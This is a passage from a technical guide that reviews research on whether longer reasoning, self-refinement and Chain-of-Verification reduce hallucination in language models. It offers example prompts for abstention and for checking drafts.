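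The share of questions answered wrongly changed much more. These are the changes on SimpleQA for the seven models that showed a clear rise or fall:

| Model | Change in wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
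| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

The other seven models showed no consistent trend.

Most of these changes came from how often the models answered. Zhao and colleagues looked at the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at a higher setting but not at a lower one, and found that the model had declined to answer 95% of them at the lower setting. The improvements came mostly from models declining more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer after longer reasoning, it switched to "I don't know" 93% of the time and found the right answer 7% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B switched to declining in 89% of such cases.

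Longer reasoning can therefore undo an instruction to abstain. The prompt for gpt-oss-20b was the same at every reasoning setting, but at the higher ones the model far more often answered instead of abstaining. Its accuracy did not consistently improve, so most of the extra answers were wrong. A developer who relies on "say 'I don't know' if you are not sure" should test that instruction again after changing the reasoning setting.

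Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more confident in a guess as it reasons. In one example, they asked gpt-oss-20b when a computer scientist had received an honour. At low reasoning effort, it declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong date.

One of their other arguments for this explanation is weak. They inferred that the model settled on the wrong answer earlier at high effort because the answer first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 46% at low effort. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the answer first appeared after about three times as many words. The model may have settled on the answer later and then spent a long time repeating it.

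They also give a theoretical reason for the small gains in accuracy. More reasoning, they argue, only reworks what the model already has and cannot add information about an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. This limits how accurate a model can be, but models that fail to recall stored facts have not reached that limit. Zhao and colleagues note that switching reasoning on can help, even though increasing it further helps little. Their results are therefore compatible with *Thinking to Recall*, which mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning.

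### Whether training a model to reason makes it less factual

Choosing a reasoning model over an ordinary one also means choosing a different training process, which can have a much larger effect than a prompt. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with related models or modes that answer without long reasoning. Developers had trained the reasoning models using two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples of long reasoning, often taken from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own reasoning and is rewarded when the final answer is right. The table shows how accuracy changed with each combination of these techniques.

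| Training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

All four models with the full process improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues found that the models that got worse often repeated the same flawed idea in different words or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. The probabilities these models assigned to their answers also became less reliable signs of correctness, which would make wrong answers harder to filter out with an external threshold.

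The comparison doesn't prove that the order of training stages caused the difference, because the models also differ in data, rewards and developers, as Yu and colleagues point out. One of the four successful pairs is Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so it compares two modes of one model, not a model before and after training. The largest drop, from 45.4% to 15.5%, may be partly due to a model that got stuck repeating itself and never gave a usable answer. Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their figures don't separate wrong answers from declined ones.

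Other researchers disagree about the full process. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the dispute and cites a 2025 study by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3 than for the earlier o1. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a model's factual accuracy from the label "reasoning model." Small models that learned to reason by copying a larger one deserve particular caution, since four of the five that Yao and colleagues compared got worse on SimpleQA.

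### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no supportable answer, however much a model knows. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, some rest on a false assumption, and others are about things that nobody knows or that depend on personal opinion. A model passes if it declines to answer, asks for the missing detail or points out the problem.

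Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training targeted. They often made up the missing information and calculated an answer from it. The models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a model could write that a number was missing and still give a definite result.

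Longer reasoning did not consistently improve abstention. When the researchers let s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed about the same on one set of word problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how that model's effort setting works.

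A system prompt describing when a model should abstain increased correct abstentions in both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly increasing unnecessary ones, so such a prompt is worth trying. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it a practical aid but doubt that it improves models' ability to reason about uncertainty.

It is unclear how far the 24% applies to leading models. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, and in Yao and colleagues' tests it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its parent. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely.

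Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, extended the comparison to six pairs of open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Half of their questions came from *AbstentionBench* and half from a set of school maths problems with one value removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as they detected that it was.

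The ordinary models were better at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reasoning models were better at solving. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes abstention worse. However, their main statistical test is on the gap between the two skills, which would also grow if training improved the answers and left abstention unchanged.

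They also found that on unanswerable questions, the models typically noticed the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then carried on. A model might estimate the missing value, for example by assuming a typical number of students on a campus, and calculate with that. Despite the instruction to stop early, the models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. People in a small comparison study took about the same time on both kinds of question and abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

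A prompt can ask for the check explicitly:

> First check whether the question contains everything you need to answer it. If something is missing, name it and stop rather than estimating it. Otherwise, reason step by step and give the answer on the last line.

This is similar to the instruction Tsvilodub and colleagues used, so it is unlikely to be enough by itself. Telling a model that the task is very important and needs detailed reasoning may make matters worse. In their tests, that wording lengthened the reasoning by about 290 tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones. Training worked better than prompting. When they rewarded models for stopping once they noticed the gap, abstention improved by about 15 percentage points and the reasoning became 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

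Models show a similar weakness on visual questions. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about video filmed inside a building. Some could not be answered from the video, such as whether the floor was wet in a bathroom that the camera never entered. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91%. Prompting and reasoning helped only slightly.

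### The missing matched comparison

Yu and colleagues object to the common claim that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. They argue that a study supporting this claim would have to make one change, such as switching reasoning on, while keeping the model, questions and graders the same. It would also have to show that the change improved reasoning ability and reduced factual reliability, each by more than a margin chosen in advance. They checked 58 sources and found none that met these conditions, even when they dropped the requirements for margins and for reporting statistical uncertainty.

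The studies have different limitations. Yao and colleagues compared models whose training differed in several respects. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning corrected more wrong answers than it overturned right ones, and they had no separate measure of reasoning ability. Zhao and colleagues varied how long the models reasoned, which isn't the same as how well. Yu and colleagues stress that the lack of a positive result leaves open whether reasoning does harm. They also accept the evidence that extra deliberation can improve recall within a single model.

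The objection is a fair criticism of broad claims about reasoning models, but a prompt writer who wants fewer false statements only needs to know whether a setting produces more of them, not whether it also improves reasoning. Zhao and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting between runs, so their results show whether it increased errors in the models they tested. For gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning clearly led to more wrong answers under that prompt.

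The *AbstentionBench* test of s1.1 comes close to meeting even the stricter standard. When the same model had a larger reasoning limit, it was more accurate on answerable problems but abstained less often on one set of unanswerable problems. Whether this counts depends on whether failing to abstain makes a model less factually reliable. Yu and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a separate matter, but a model that makes up a dog's weight to calculate a dose is making an unsupported claim, which is a hallucination by their own definition.

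All the commercial models in these studies have since had successors, so the figures are a poor guide to the models a developer would choose today. A developer can instead run the same test at two reasoning settings. If higher effort mainly replaces "I don't know" with wrong answers, the lower setting is better for that task, and it costs less.

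## Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer

Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, makes answers more accurate only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often this happens.

### The Self-Refine loop

The best-known version is Self-Refine, from Madaan and colleagues. It uses three prompts, and each call to the model sees something different.

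| Call | What the model sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The task prompt and the question | A first answer |
| Feedback | The feedback prompt, the question and the latest draft | A criticism, sometimes with scores |
| Revision | The revision prompt, the question, and all drafts and feedback so far | A new draft |

The program alternates feedback and revision calls until it reaches a fixed number of rounds (usually at most four in the paper) or the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score or a remark that nothing needs fixing. The last draft normally becomes the answer, but in tasks where the feedback includes scores, the program can pick the highest-scoring draft instead.

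Most of the prompts contain worked examples, but the ones for making code more readable are short enough to copy. The feedback prompt shows the code, asks for one suggestion and tells the model not to fix anything yet. The revision prompt repeats the code and the suggestion, then adds "Now fix the code."

Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback that identifies the faulty passage and suggests a fix. For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the feedback was that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. Such detail mattered much more for some tasks than for others. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. The differences were much smaller for speeding up code (27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%).

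The table shows the main results for two of the models, before and after refinement.

| Task | Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment | Judge's preference | 11.4% → 43.2% | 3.8% → 36.2% |
| Dialogue responses | Judge's preference | 40.1% → 59.9% | 25.4% → 74.6% |
| Inventing acronyms | Judge's preference | 27.2% → 37.2% | 30.4% → 56.0% |
| Readable code | Well-named variables | 27.7% → 63.1% | 27.4% → 56.2% |
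| Faster code | Programs optimised | 23.9% → 27.5% | 27.3% → 36.0% |
| Using all the given words | Words included | 44.0% → 67.0% | 15.0% → 45.0% |
| Maths problems | Problems solved | 74.8% → 75.0% | 92.9% → 93.1% |

The preference figures come from a judge model that compared unrefined answers with refined ones. On dialogue, the judge preferred GPT-4's refined response 74.6% of the time, but this doesn't measure how many of the refined responses were good. Later rounds of refinement helped less than the first. In the task of using all the given words, the average over three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round, then to 46.7% and 49.7%.

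On the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about 25% of them were wrong. Even if every objection it raised was justified, it missed at least three quarters of its errors.

Madaan and colleagues also used the answer key to send only wrong solutions back for revision. This raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.8 percentage points and ChatGPT's by 1.4. They present this as a separate experiment, but their description of the maths task suggests that they used the answer key in the main runs too. If so, the models' unaided results may be worse than those in the table.

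### When revision pays

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. When it reviews its answers, it flags 40% of the wrong ones and corrects half of those, which is 60 answers. It also flags 10% of the 700 right ones and makes half of those wrong, which is 35. The net gain is 25 right answers. If it instead flags 20% of the right answers and still makes half of those wrong, it loses 70, for a net loss of 10.

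In general, revision increases the number of right answers when

w × h × r > (1 − w) × f × s

where w is the share of drafts that are wrong, h is the share of wrong drafts that the model flags, r is the share of those that it repairs, f is the share of right drafts that it flags, and s is the share of those that it spoils. In the example, revision stops paying once the model flags more than about 17% of its right answers.

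A more accurate model needs better criticism to benefit from revision, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the model in the example gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, revision at the original rates corrects 20 answers and spoils 45. At those rates, revision improves accuracy only if more than 20% of the drafts are wrong.

The developer can also have the program replace flagged answers with "I don't know" instead of asking for a rewrite. The table uses the original example and the net scores introduced earlier, which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention.

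| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 700 | 300 | 0 | 400 | −200 |
| Flagged answers rewritten | 725 | 275 | 0 | 450 | −100 |
| Flagged answers withheld | 630 | 180 | 190 | 450 | 90 |

At a penalty of 1, the two policies are equally good. At a penalty of 3, withholding is much better because it removes all 120 wrong answers the model flagged, while rewriting leaves half of them wrong and adds 35 new errors.

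A developer can measure these rates by saving the first drafts and grading them along with the final answers. They can then apply McNemar's test to the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers. With 60 repaired and 35 spoiled, the p-value is about 0.01. On a test of 100 questions, the same rates would produce about six repaired answers and three or four spoiled ones, which is too few to distinguish the improvement from chance.

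### Whether models can correct themselves unaided

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier successes depended on help a real user wouldn't have. Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The team repeated this procedure, then let the models decide whether to keep an answer. They allowed up to two rounds of review on maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA) and closed-book questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

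| Model and test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If the model revises only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, its accuracy cannot fall. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half the errors within two tries, raising accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so most of its gain required no insight into its mistakes.

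Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. Some of the drops are small and come from small samples, such as the 100 HotpotQA questions, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Its score after the first round was 38.1%, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

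Huang and colleagues' other main objection concerned a task in which the model had to use all the given words. Madaan and colleagues never clearly stated this requirement in their drafting prompt, but in the feedback prompt they asked the model which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the drafting prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in a single call. Madaan and colleagues had reported 67.0% after refinement, which took seven calls. Refining the better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. A developer should therefore put every requirement in the first prompt before adding a refinement loop.

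One round of review takes three model calls, which could instead generate three independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues found that such a vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar objections to the wider literature up to May 2024. They counted an experiment as fair only if the first answer was the best the model could give with the information available to the critic. By this standard, they found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected its own answers in general tasks. They also criticised *Self-Refine* for generating first answers with prompts whose examples didn't match the task. In the prompt for reversing sentiment, one example only tones a very positive review down to a positive one instead of making it negative.

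They concluded that the main difficulty is producing reliable feedback, because models can usually use feedback well once they have it. The hand analysis in *Self-Refine* supports this. Of 35 failed refinements in maths and code, 94% came from feedback that misplaced the error or proposed the wrong fix, and 6% from a failure to carry out good advice.

Kamoi and colleagues allow exceptions for answers that are easier to check than to produce. A model can check whether a sentence contains five given words, for example, or check a list of politicians one name at a time, as Chain-of-Verification does. They also accept that external feedback works. Running a program can reveal an error that the model would not find by rereading the code. A web search can help too, but the fair comparison is with a model that searched before it wrote the draft.

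Newer results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on all six tests where it was tried, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on commonsense questions to 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The largest gain, on GPQA, is the least convincing. The models' average starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on questions that normally have four options. Something was probably wrong with the first prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers, and a second call may have fixed it. Each test also had only about 100 questions, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5.5 points, slightly more than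 the 5.3 from Self-Refine, with fewer calls.

The results also conflict less with those of Huang and colleagues than they first appear to. Huang and colleagues adapted their prompts for maths and commonsense questions from an earlier method called RCI. Tie and colleagues also tested RCI, which raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 3.7 on the commonsense questions. The outcome evidently depends on how the prompts ask for criticism as well as on the model's age. Among reasoning models, QwQ improved on most tests, but DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues put in that group, hardly benefited.

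Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. One example was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it had the necessary knowledge. Tsui measures this gap as a "blind spot":

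blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, while reasoning models had little or none.

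Tsui attributes the difference to training. In several datasets commonly used to train chat models, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of reasoning traces, the typical example contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, but this requires writing the start of the model's reply, which most commercial models don't let users do.

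These findings suggest presenting a draft for review in a new chat, as if someone else had written it. The benefit is probably much smaller than 64.5% implies, because planted mistakes are not typical of the ones models make. When Tsui took real errors from models' maths and factual answers and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

The main test also contains no correct answers, so it can't measure how many of them a model inclined to find errors would change to wrong ones. "Wait" could cause such changes, since Wang and colleagues often found "But wait" in reasoning where Qwen3 moved away from a correct answer.

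### Medical records and invented software packages

Most of these experiments measured reasoning. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested self-critique on a grounded task that is closer to ordinary hallucination. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge summaries. A critic should be able to catch errors like one in the dataset, where a model wrote that a patient's haemoglobin had not improved but, in the same sentence, gave the values as 9.0 and then 11.6.

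In the *Med-HEAL* procedure, the model first drafts an answer and looks for the most serious error in it. If it finds none, it keeps the draft. Otherwise the program retrieves a correctly answered question about a similar patient, and the model writes a new answer of two or three sentences "based strictly on the discharge summary". Finally, the model checks the revision and goes back to the draft if the revision seems worse.

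GPT-4o graded the answers against a reference. Liao and colleagues published both the raw scores and scores adjusted for the grader's estimated errors.

| Model | Adjusted accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% → 50.4% | 53.8% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% → 85.9% | 76.9% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% → 94.1% | 89.1% → 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% → 92.8% | 88.7% → 92.6% |
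| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% → 98.0% | 92.4% → 93.4% |

They report significant improvements for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. The exact sizes of the changes are doubtful, because applying their adjustment formula to the raw scores reproduces their adjusted starting scores but not their adjusted final scores. With the formula, Qwen2.5 would gain 4.9 points instead of 1.2, and BioMistral would lose 3.8 points instead of gaining 2.3. The other four models improved under both the reported and the recalculated scores.

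The critique may not explain all of the gain, since the revision call also included a retrieved example and a stricter instruction than the first call. For most of the models, neither addition seems to explain the gain by itself. Showing a correct example without any critique slightly lowered the raw scores of every model except Qwen3, and so did a prompt to extract the evidence first and answer from it alone. Qwen3 did better with that prompt than with the full procedure.

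The final check may matter as much as the critique, because it lets the program reject a bad revision, but Liao and colleagues don't report results without this check. The full procedure took roughly two to four times as long as producing a single answer.

BioMistral, a model specialised in medicine, could not critique its answers properly and often produced unrelated biomedical text when asked to find its mistake. Long records also filled most of its context window, leaving little room for the instructions and the example.

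Researchers have also tried self-refinement on code generation, where models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can collect the names models often invent and register packages under them. This hallucination is unusually easy to verify because a program can check each name against the official list of packages, without a human or model judge.

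Early studies by Spracklen and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues found that the rate of invented packages depends on the model, its size and the programming language, according to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026). *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several remedies, and the table gives some of its results for Python, pooled over the models. The paper's label for the second method is "S-Ref", presumably short for self-refinement.

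| Method | Packages named | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 79,965 | 24.7% |
| S-Ref | 39,465 | 19.0% |
| Always choosing the likeliest next word | 47,796 | 19.3% |
| Supplying retrieved information | 59,910 | 11.5% |

Self-refinement did no better than always choosing the most likely next word, which needs only one call to the model. Retrieval, which adds information from outside the model, worked much better than either. Self-refinement's advantage over ordinary generation shrinks from 5.7 to 3.9 points if the grading wrongly counts Python's built-in modules as invented packages.

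With self-refinement, the models named half as many packages. If both methods ran on the same requests, the number of real packages fell from about 60,200 to 32,000, so users would have lost many useful recommendations along with the invented ones. The total may instead be lower because the methods ran on different models or requests.

Pooling results across models can also mislead, because models that name more packages have more weight in the pooled rate. Of the eight models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named the most packages, 100,896, and 48% of them were invented. If self-refinement only made that model name fewer packages, the pooled rate would fall even though no model had become more accurate. Developers therefore need the figures for the specific model they are using.

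### How a failed revision looks

A model may abandon a correct answer because the prompt implies that the answer is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it replied that it had made a mistake, and it ended up with a wrong total.

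More neutral wording doesn't reliably prevent this. Llama-2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before any review. One round of review with a prompt stating that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" reduced this to 43.5%, while a request to verify the answer and explain reduced it only to 58.0%. On CommonSenseQA, the request to verify lowered accuracy more than the neutral wording did.

The model can also make the opposite mistake and approve a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did with the wrong maths solutions. A clean review is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. In the 1,000-question example, 810 answers pass without a flag and 180 of those (22%) are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers before the review.

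Revision can also change how many claims an answer makes. Feedback that only points out errors tends to shorten answers, while feedback to add detail can lead the model to make new claims. In the dialogue task, Madaan and colleagues had the model score responses on ten qualities, including "informative" and "specific", but not on whether they were true. If a model scored "Ilse Varga was a Hungarian chess player" on those qualities, its feedback would probably be to add specifics, and it might then guess a birthplace and a date in the next draft. Comparing the number of claims and the share that are unsupported in the first and last drafts would reveal both kinds of change.

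A higher score doesn't guarantee that a later draft is better. In one worked example in the acronym prompt, "Computer Science Conference and Education" is first shortened to CSCE, which gets 2 points out of 5 with the comment that it isn't well known. The revised acronym, CSCLE, gets the same comment but 5 points, which accounts for the entire rise in the total score. The revision also changed the title being abbreviated, which in a grounded task would be an unsupported change to the source.

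Some loops keep changing the answer without settling. With the neutral review prompt, Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round and 36.5% after two. In another acronym example, four successive drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 points out of 25. The prompt can cause this. One of the examples for reversing sentiment contains a statement that a review is already as negative as possible, followed by a request for an even more negative one.

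A revision prompt can guard against several of these failures at once:

> Here are a question and a draft answer. The draft may be entirely correct.
>
> 1. List any claims you have a specific reason to think are wrong, and give the reason. If there are none, reply "No change" and stop.
> 2. Otherwise, rewrite the draft. Correct each listed claim if you know the right answer, and delete it if you do not. Do not add new claims or change anything else.

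This wording is untested, and the results for Llama-2 suggest that its second sentence won't be enough to stop the model from changing right answers. The program should allow one round of revision by default and keep the first draft as a candidate for the final answer. In the dialogue task, Self-Refine chose the highest-scoring response but excluded the first draft, so it replaced the draft even when it was good.

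## Checking a draft with separate verification questions

A model often repeats its draft's mistakes if it can see the draft while checking it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids this. The model turns its draft into short questions, then answers them without seeing the draft. This can correct a mistake if the model gets the fact right when asked about it alone, but it will confirm a mistake that the model makes every time.

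### The four steps

The four steps are to draft an answer, plan verification questions, answer them and write the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for politicians born in New York City. The original prompts guide each step with three worked examples. The prompts below use plain instructions instead, an approach Dhuliawala and colleagues expect to work with a capable model.

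The first call sees only the question:

> Name some politicians who were born in New York City.

Suppose the model's draft is "Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg". The second call plans the checks:

> Question: Name some politicians who were born in New York City.
>
> Draft: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg.
>
> For each name, write a question that checks whether it belongs on the list. Do not put the expected answer in the question.

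The model writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and the same question for the other two. The program sends each question in a new chat, so the third call sees nothing but this:

> Where was Hillary Clinton born?

The model answers Chicago. In the fourth and fifth calls it answers Queens, New York City, for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The last call sees the draft again, together with the answers:

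> Question: Name some politicians who were born in New York City.
>
> Draft: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg.
>
> From another source: Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago. Donald Trump was born in Queens, New York City. Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston.
>
> Rewrite the list, keeping only the names that fit both the question and the other source. Do not add new names.

Only Trump remains. The phrase "From another source" comes from the original prompts, although the "source" is the same model. The ban on new names is an addition to those prompts, because a name that first appears in the final answer has not been checked.

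The verification questions should ask for the fact rather than a yes or no. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. On one set of 55 list questions, 22% of the names in the final lists were right when the verification questions were open, and 19% when they were yes-or-no. Because the set is so small, the example is better evidence than the percentages.

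### Joint, two-step and factored versions

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several ways of answering the verification questions. For each method, the table shows what the prompt contains when the model answers, and how many model calls a ten-claim draft needs with one question per claim.

| Version | What the model sees when it answers | Calls for ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and all the questions, which it writes and answers in one call | 3 |
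| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft | 4 |
| Factored | One question at a time | 13 |
| Factor+revise | One question at a time; a further call then compares each answer with the draft | 23 |

The factored version needs 13 calls: one for the draft, one for the plan, ten for the answers and one for the final text. Factor+revise adds ten comparisons, each of which labels a claim as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent with the separate answer. Most of these calls are short and can run at the same time, so the user waits for four rounds with the factored version and five with factor+revise.

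A developer can save calls by limiting the number of questions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used a factored version with two to four questions, which takes at most seven calls. Four questions may be enough for a short piece of reasoning, but they would leave at least six claims unchecked in an answer with ten.

The draft is hidden because a language model writes text that fits what is in its prompt. If the draft lists Clinton among people born in New York City, "New York" becomes a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. The two-step version removes the draft's influence, but the answers can still affect one another because the model writes them in one call. The factored version also removes the answers' influence on one another.

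### The original results

The 2023 experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta that was not trained to follow instructions. The table covers three of the four tasks. The first was 56 questions asking for people with a certain profession born in a certain city. The second was 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, and the third was writing biographies. The table's counts for the last two tasks are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

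| Task | Version | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names per list | Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| | Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| | Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| | Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |
| Short answers per 100 expected | Draft only | 38 | 57 | 40% |
| | Joint | 42 | 42 | 50% |
| | Factored | 46 | 46 | 50% |
| Facts per biography | Draft only | 9.3 | 7.3 | 55.9% |
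| | Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 | 60.8% |
| | Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 | 63.7% |
| | Factor+revise | 8.8 | 3.5 | 71.4% |

On the lists, the whole gain came from dropping names. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The average list shrank from three and a half names to one. The check did better than dropping names at random, which would have left the share of right names at 17%. But the final lists still had more wrong names than right ones, so an empty list would have scored better under a penalty of 1 per error.

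The closed-book questions give the best evidence that the method can correct answers as well as delete them. With the factored version, the model gave almost as many answers as before (92 per 100 expected, down from 95), but eight more were right.

In the biographies, factor+revise removed about half of the wrong facts and only about 5% of the right ones. The plain factored version removed about 20% of the right ones. Comparing each claim with its answer in a separate call therefore seems to preserve correct facts, which may justify the ten extra calls. An automatic grader produced these scores by checking each fact against retrieved text.

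The evidence for hiding the draft is consistent but not strong. The versions that hid it did at least as well as the joint version on every task, but some differences were small. The gap between 29% and 36% on the 56 list questions, for example, could easily be due to chance.

The fourth task, which the paper calls harder, used lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The paper reports that the factored version raised the share of correct names from 12% to 22%, but some of its percentages don't match the counts printed beside them. For the two-step version, it reports 21%, while its counts of 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong names per list give 49%. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) adds that this task was an easier, filtered version of an existing dataset because it left out every question that combines several conditions.

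Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that only about 17% of the names in the model's lists of people were right, but that the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. So of every 100 names, at least 53 of the 83 wrong ones came with a correct answer to the separate question, and these are the kind of error the method is meant to catch. Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent such errors. When the researchers asked a related model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to think step by step, its wrong names rose from 3.93 to 8.92 per list and its right ones only from 0.55 to 0.75.

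### Tests on newer models

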